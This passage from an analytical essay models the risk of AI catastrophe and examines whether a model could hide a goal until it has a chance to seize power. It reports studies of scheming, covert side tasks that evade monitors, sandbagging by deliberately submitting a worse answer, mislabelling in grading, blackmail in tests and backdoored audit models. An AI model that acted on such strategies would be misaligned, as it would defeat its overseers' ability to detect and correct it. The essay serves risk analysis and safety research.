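Anthropic's expectation that somebody would notice is reasonable when the spread takes more than a week, as in the top row. In the Hugging Face attack, most of the active agents joined within hours, which is closer to the bottom row.

To estimate the risk of catastrophe, a forecaster multiplies the chance that an outbreak starts, the chance that it spreads to every copy, and the chance that a full outbreak ends in catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an outbreak each year and a one-in-1,000 chance that a full outbreak ends in catastrophe. The annual risk from full outbreaks alone is then about one in 15,000 if the number of misbehaving copies doubles every hour, and one in 290 million if it doubles every day.

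How people respond to an outbreak also affects the risk in later years. Let *k* be the share of the risk that remains after they respond. If *k* is 0.5, the 10 per cent chance falls to 5 per cent the next year. When OpenAI wiped the message board in July, *k* was close to 1, because the agents still had the same tendencies and the same impossible tasks.

Changing the conditions that all the copies share can reduce failures much more. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software.

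The chance of stopping an outbreak in time depends partly on how quickly staff respond, which companies can measure. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outbreak that doubled every hour would grow by about 40 per cent in that time, but the time limit only helps if something raises an alert.

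## Does a system that waits for an opportunity need a yes-or-no variable?

An AI system that hid its goals until it was confident of succeeding might not alarm anyone until it was too late to respond. Carlsmith considers this possibility when discussing whether people could correct misaligned systems after deployment. A system with long-term objectives might keep behaving well long after its release, because openly seeking power wouldn't yet be worth the risk of getting caught. Its incentives could change later. In his example, other misaligned systems disrupt civilisation so badly that cooperating may no longer serve this one better than seizing power.

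A system that waits for an opportunity to seize power won't have openly tried before one arrives, so a forecaster who relied on its past rate of attempts would call it safe the day before it acted. This is the strongest argument for keeping a yes-or-no variable in the estimate, because the system either has goals of this kind or doesn't, and its past attempts are poor evidence of which is true.

### What 5,000 clean tests rule out

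Suppose a company considers three hypotheses about a new model. The model might be *benign*, and never seek power. It might be *erratic*, and try to gain power on one input in 1,000 whatever the circumstances. Or it might be *waiting*, with a stable hidden goal that it will act on only when it is likely to succeed. The company assigns these hypotheses probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent. It then runs 5,000 tests, none of which offers a real opportunity to gain power, and the model passes them all.

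A benign or waiting model was certain to pass, while an erratic one had a chance of 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. Multiplying each starting credence by the chance of passing gives 0.8, 0.001 and 0.05. Dividing each of these by their sum, 0.851, gives the new credences.

| Hypothesis | Before the tests | After 5,000 clean tests | Chance of catastrophe if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 80% | 94% | 0 |
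| Erratic | 15% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| Waiting | 5% | 5.9% | 2% |

The figures in the last column are also invented. They are based on the assumptions that an erratic model would make about 1,000 attempts in a million inputs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and that a waiting model has a 2 per cent chance of finding its opportunity and causing a catastrophe.

The tests raised the estimate of overall risk slightly, from 0.115 per cent to 0.118 per cent. They almost eliminated the erratic hypothesis, but most of the risk came from the waiting hypothesis, which is now a little more likely. The tests were still worth running, because the company would have learned from a failure that it had an erratic model to fix. But another million clean tests of the same kind would leave the waiting hypothesis at 5.9 per cent, because the benign hypothesis stays 16 times as likely as the waiting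 one however many tests the model passes.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the 5 per cent the company started with. Carlsmith gives a reason to set it higher. Many different objectives would give a strategically aware system a reason to behave well in training, since good behaviour leads to deployment and more influence, but few involve valuing good behaviour for its own sake. So training that selects for good behaviour might often produce systems that behave well only as a means to something else. He adds that the best-performing systems might instead be those that care about what their trainers want.

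Anthropic offers some evidence for a lower figure. Its researchers have deliberately trained misaligned models, and they haven't found that small changes to the company's normal training readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. Anthropic has limited confidence that this result applies to Claude Mythos Preview, because the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable.

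### One hidden goal, fifty contexts

A hidden goal would affect a model's behaviour in all the contexts where it might see an opportunity. If a forecaster replaced the yes-or-no variable with a separate rate for each context, including high rates for these, the forecast would leave out that connection. Suppose a model does 50 kinds of sensitive work, and the forecaster puts the chance that it would try to seize power at 5 per cent for each kind. The chance that it would try in at least one of them is 92 per cent if the 50 possibilities are independent, but 5 per cent if they all depend only on whether the model has one particular goal.

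The yes-or-no variable also affects how much a forecaster should infer from a single incident. Suppose a company catches a model seizing power. If the company finds that a strange phrase in one document caused this, the incident is weak evidence about the model's behaviour elsewhere, but if it finds that the model was pursuing a hidden goal, the forecaster should also raise the estimate for the other 49 kinds of work.

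These considerations suggest a mixed model, with a yes-or-no variable for strategic misalignment and rates for everything else. Let *h* be the probability that the system is strategically misaligned, and *q* the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it is. When the risk from other misbehaviour is small, the total is approximately

*h* × *q* + (1 − *h*) × Σ *n_c* × *p_c* × *s_c*,

where the sum is the weighted sum of exposure, rate and stakes for systems without such a goal. In the example after the tests, the first term is about 0.12 per cent and the second is about one in a million.

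The same repair can also affect the two terms differently. Retraining a model on its observed failures should reduce the rates in the second term. For the first, Carlsmith warns that penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies people would detect. He also expects more capable systems to produce fewer visible failures, whether or not they are better aligned, because they will be better at predicting what people will notice. The rate of misbehaviour could therefore fall while *h* stays the same.

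### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 draws a similar distinction between coherent misaligned goals and context-dependent misalignment, and the April update on Mythos Preview defines both. In coherent misalignment, the model acts as a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent, and misaligned computations influence most of what it does, even when its behaviour looks fine. In context-dependent misalignment, the model is more like a collection of sub-agents that are active in different situations. At least one is misaligned, but the model may be genuinely safe when no misaligned one is active.

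Anthropic describes a spectrum that runs from a model whose misalignment is fully coherent to one that misbehaves with low probability on one unique prompt. Misalignment at either end could be careful and covert, so secrecy alone doesn't distinguish them.

Anthropic expects less harm from context-dependent misalignment partly because of where it comes from. A model may pick up bad patterns from its pretraining text that later training suppresses in only some situations. Anthropic believes this is why Claude models have resorted to blackmail in tests. Training examples that look harmless individually may also combine to teach the model something unintended. Anthropic sees no reason to expect misalignment from these sources to be strategic, covert or consistent across contexts, so it doesn't expect such misalignment to pose a risk of significant harm, at least at current levels of capability.

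A coherently misaligned model could also coordinate across sessions, taking a small step in one that makes a larger step possible later. A model with a narrow trigger could do this only if the trigger kept recurring or if its first misaligned act let it control the inputs to later sessions. Coherent misalignment is also more likely to appear during training, so if it survives, training may have selected for a version that hides well. A flaw that never appeared in training has not been selected for concealment and may be obvious when it does appear. A model that misbehaves only very rarely can still help supervise other models if its failures are independent of theirs.

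Anthropic makes an exception for harms that need only a few actions, such as tampering with a decisive safety experiment. If a model's trigger reliably appeared when the model had a good opportunity to cause such harm, a narrow flaw could be very dangerous even without a long-term plan.

Anthropic expects such combinations to be rare, but triggers and opportunities can have features in common. For example, training might leave a model with a tendency to ignore rules whenever it is told that a job is urgent and that nobody is available to check the work. Those instructions also describe a good opportunity. This model would have no hidden goal, so it would belong in the second term of the mixed formula. Its high rate in high-stakes contexts could make that term much larger than the one in a million above.

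### Can current models keep a secret?

The company's credence in the waiting hypothesis stayed at 5.9 per cent only because the example assumed that a waiting model never reveals itself during testing. If it instead revealed itself once in 2,000 tests on average, by misjudging an opportunity or mentioning its goal in its written reasoning, it would have only an 8 per cent chance of passing all 5,000. The company's credence would then fall to about 0.5 per cent, and the overall risk would fall from 0.115 to about 0.01 per cent.

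This is essentially how Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview isn't waiting. If the model shows no dangerous tendencies in testing, then either it has none, it is hiding them, or the tests didn't bring them out. Anthropic is moderately confident that the model isn't hiding any, because it doesn't seem good enough at keeping secrets.

Researchers gave recent Claude models a password and told them never to reveal it, but an AI investigator extracted it in long conversations often enough that none of the models could reliably keep it secret. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of runs with long written reasoning, compared with roughly none for earlier models.

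Waiting also requires good judgement about when to act. Researchers told Mythos Preview to attempt the side task only when it was confident of going unnoticed. With the most effective wording, it attempted only one of the SHADE-Arena tasks and succeeded about 35 per cent of the time, much more often than usual. But on a second set of tasks, the same instruction made its attempts less successful. Anthropic concludes that the model probably can't reliably pick its best opportunities, though the experiments don't closely match the situations that worry the company.

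A strategic system could act at random on a tiny share of inputs instead of waiting for a perfect opportunity, so testers would probably see nothing. Anthropic tested whether models could perform a harmless action at a chosen low rate. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could do so when researchers supplied an obvious source of randomness or a method for using one, and Mythos Preview was worse at it. In more realistic conditions, every model's rate fell to zero. A future model that used this strategy to pursue a hidden goal would look erratic in the records, and a forecaster would put its failures in the wrong term of the mixed formula.

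These results may not generalize. The researchers put the secret in the model's instructions, and a model might find it easier to conceal a goal that training had instilled. A technical error also let the software that scores the model see its private reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes, which may have taught it something about hiding its thoughts. And in one test of research ability, Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good answers to choose from and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. This single transcript shows the model adjusting its performance to what an observer might think, though it doesn't establish a hidden long-term goal.

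### Auditing models that are misaligned on purpose

Researchers can test an audit directly by training a misaligned model and seeing whether auditors find the problem. Anthropic says it has run four such exercises on the methods it uses in practice. The auditors succeeded in all but the latest.

In that exercise, researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only after several sessions that shared a memory file. They hadn't trained it to conceal this behaviour or to avoid mentioning it in unfamiliar situations, but the audit still missed it. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's work did detect the bugs, and its checks on training data flagged the examples that had taught the model to insert them.

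The successes involved easier targets in some respects. An automated audit and a human auditor correctly identified three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that researchers had trained to undermine Anthropic, and didn't flag two harmless ones. However, nobody had explicitly trained the three to hide. In other work, the automated method rated four subtly misaligned versions of Sonnet 4 as less well aligned than ordinary versions. A brief manual review found very worrying deception in all four, and milder problems in the ordinary versions. Only one major exercise used a model that researchers had extensively optimised to make its flaw hard to find, and that model was the much smaller Haiku 3.5.

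The model that the audit missed had a narrow trigger, which happened not to appear in the audit or in Anthropic's ordinary use of the model. It wasn't waiting for a chance to succeed. The failure is therefore mainly evidence that auditors can overlook input-dependent misalignment, as Anthropic says it expected. The exercises are weaker evidence about a capable model with a goal of its own, because in each case the researchers chose the misbehaviour and trained the model to show it.

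Anthropic's confidence on this point has also declined. METR's (2026) outside review of the company's Opus 4.6 assessment lists among its main claims that the model was "very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals". Anthropic makes a similar claim about Mythos Preview with only moderate confidence, because the new model is better at covert work.

Anthropic also relies on the record of earlier models, which people have used heavily without seeing signs of coherent misaligned goals. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls this argument weak and notes that Anthropic admits it. Anthropic accepts that a model might decide it couldn't risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for many months after its public release. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and earlier models, because it would expect to have seen some clumsier attempts along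 the way.

That expectation is reasonable if strategic ability improves gradually. But Carlsmith points out that, for a system, understanding the benefits of power may be closely related to understanding the consequences of getting caught. If so, the period in which models make clumsy attempts to seize power could be very short or never occur. Redwood Research makes a similar point about misalignment that spreads between copies.

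All these methods also measure something other than the property in question. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) notes that developers can't safely put an advanced system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and judge how relevant the results are. The proxies may fail together, for example if the model recognises that it is being tested.

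### A perceived opportunity is also an input

A weakness in the case for the yes-or-no variable is that a waiting system's behavior also depends on its inputs. The system behaves well on most inputs and seeks power on those that suggest it would succeed. It therefore looks like an unusually dangerous kind of system that misbehaves only sometimes.

A system that waits for an opportunity to seize power may not fail the test in Carlsmith's premise 3. If the opportunity never comes, the system might never seek power on any input it receives, which would make it practically PS-aligned. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include misleading people about one's goals, so a system that lies to its testers in order to get released has already failed the test, but one that has had no reason to lie, because nobody has asked the right question, has not. The yes-or-no variable that handles waiting is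 therefore whether the system has a stable goal that would lead it to seize power. Unlike the variable in premise 3, it doesn't depend on what the system happens to encounter.

If that variable were defined broadly, so that being willing to take and keep power when it is easy enough counts as a yes, it would be almost as uninformative as a literal premise 3. Nearly all humans would get a yes, as Carlsmith's example of the billion-dollar cheque illustrates, and a capable AI system probably would too.

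Anthropic's definition suggests a way to separate the two cases, because it refers to the computations that influence a model's behaviour, and these could differ between models that behave identically. Most people who would pick up the cheque aren't looking for one, and the possibility of finding one doesn't affect what they do. A system that waits in the strong sense would be checking for its opportunity all along, and its goal would influence its everyday decisions, including its decisions to behave well.

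Even among systems that are actively waiting, some would be more patient than others. Suppose three systems each have a hidden goal but differ in how likely success must be before they act. Opportunities arrive at random, averaging ten a year with a 10 per cent chance of success, one a year with a 50 per cent chance, and one a century with a 99 per cent chance. After a failed attempt, people shut the system down.

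| Lowest chance of success it will accept | Acts within a year | Succeeds within a year | Succeeds within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.99% | 14% | 14% |
| 50% | 64% | 32% | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The yes-or-no variable is "yes" for all three systems, but their risks over a year differ by a factor of about 30. The most patient system is the safest of the three only because near-certain opportunities are so rare. If growing capabilities and wider access produced one every month, it would become the most dangerous.

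Patience also affects how much a forecaster can infer from a clean record. If the forecaster starts with the three systems equally likely, then after a year without an attempt the first is practically ruled out, the second is at 27 per cent and the third at 73 per cent. Unlike the 5,000 tests, a year of real use contains real opportunities, so a clean year is evidence against a hidden goal that would have led the system to act on them, but very little evidence against one that would have led it to wait for something better. In the mixed formula, these differences belong in *q*, which can't be one fixed number for every waiting system.

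### Do goals come in degrees of stability?

Goals can also vary in how long they last. Carlsmith observes that a system with short-term objectives has much less reason to deceive people or gather resources, because the benefits come only later. A system whose goal lasts for one task can wait only until the task ends. If it writes the goal into a memory file, the goal might last for weeks. A goal in the model's weights could be present in every copy.

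A strategic system would have some reason to make its goals more stable. Carlsmith, following Bostrom, lists protecting one's own objectives among the aims that are useful for almost any other goal, since a system that lets people change its goal is less likely to achieve the original one. But a system needs a fairly stable goal before it can protect it.

One way to measure stability is the probability *g* that a model will have the same misaligned goal in a new session as in the last one. *g* is 1 for a model with a perfectly stable goal and close to zero for a model that misbehaves only because of an odd phrase. If a plan needs 20 separate sessions to cooperate, and they don't share a trigger, the chance that all of them have the goal is *g*²⁰. This is 82 per cent if *g* is 0.99, 12 per cent if *g* is 0.9, and about one in a million if *g* is 0.5.

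A yes-or-no variable can be a good approximation for long plans, even though stability is a matter of degree, because only models near the top of the scale have much chance of carrying such a plan through. The rest can count as a no. Poisoning a later model's training data may require such a plan, since Anthropic says it would take more than one session. For a harm that takes only one session, the chance of carrying it through is *g*. A model with a *g* of 0.5 is then half as dangerous as one with a perfectly stable goal, so counting it as a no would be a serious mistake.

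### What would tell the two kinds apart?

Good behaviour in tests followed by bad behaviour elsewhere isn't enough to show that a system has a strategy. Carlsmith describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. His program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" during it. When Ofria varied the test to make it harder to recognise, they evolved to do the things that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, so some of them passed. These behaviours evolved because selection removed the organisms that reproduced faster during the test, and presumably none of the organisms had a plan.

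A more useful experiment would vary only how likely misbehaviour is to succeed. If the model is waiting for an opportunity, it should misbehave more often as its chances improve. If it is reacting to a strange phrase, its behaviour should depend on whether the phrase is present, whatever its chances. The grading experiment by Lynch and colleagues comes close to this. Mythos Preview mislabelled far more transcripts when accurate labels would discourage behaviour it approved of. It was responding to consequences for future training, as we would expect if it had a goal about future models. But judges often openly acknowledged the refusal in their reasoning before mislabelling it, which a careful schemer wouldn't do.

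Researchers can also change what a model believes about its situation. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals in Mythos Preview that represent the idea of being in a test. A waiting model that stopped suspecting a test should become more willing to act. Mythos Preview became somewhat more cooperative with harmful instructions, but the effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation was limited. This is some evidence against the waiting hypothesis, and ordinary clean tests can't provide this kind of evidence. But Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the method would reliably expose a waiting model, and it didn't use the method in its most realistic tests.

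The most direct evidence would be misaligned computation on ordinary inputs, where the model is behaving well. A model waiting for an opportunity should show some on nearly all of these inputs, while a model with a narrow trigger should show none. Anthropic cautions that even a perfect view of a model's internal workings might not be enough to tell whether a piece of reasoning counts as misaligned. For example, a model that considers whether anyone is watching might be planning something or just working out whether it is in a test.

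Behaviour over time could also help distinguish a shared goal from a set of separate quirks. If a model took different actions in unrelated contexts that all served the same end, such as weakening a monitor in one and saving a password in another, a shared goal would be the better explanation.

It is hard to give a system a realistic opportunity to take power without revealing that it is being tested, because the opportunity itself may make the system suspicious. AISI improved the software around its tests until models could no longer reliably distinguish the test environment from real deployment, but the tasks themselves still revealed that its alignment tests were tests.
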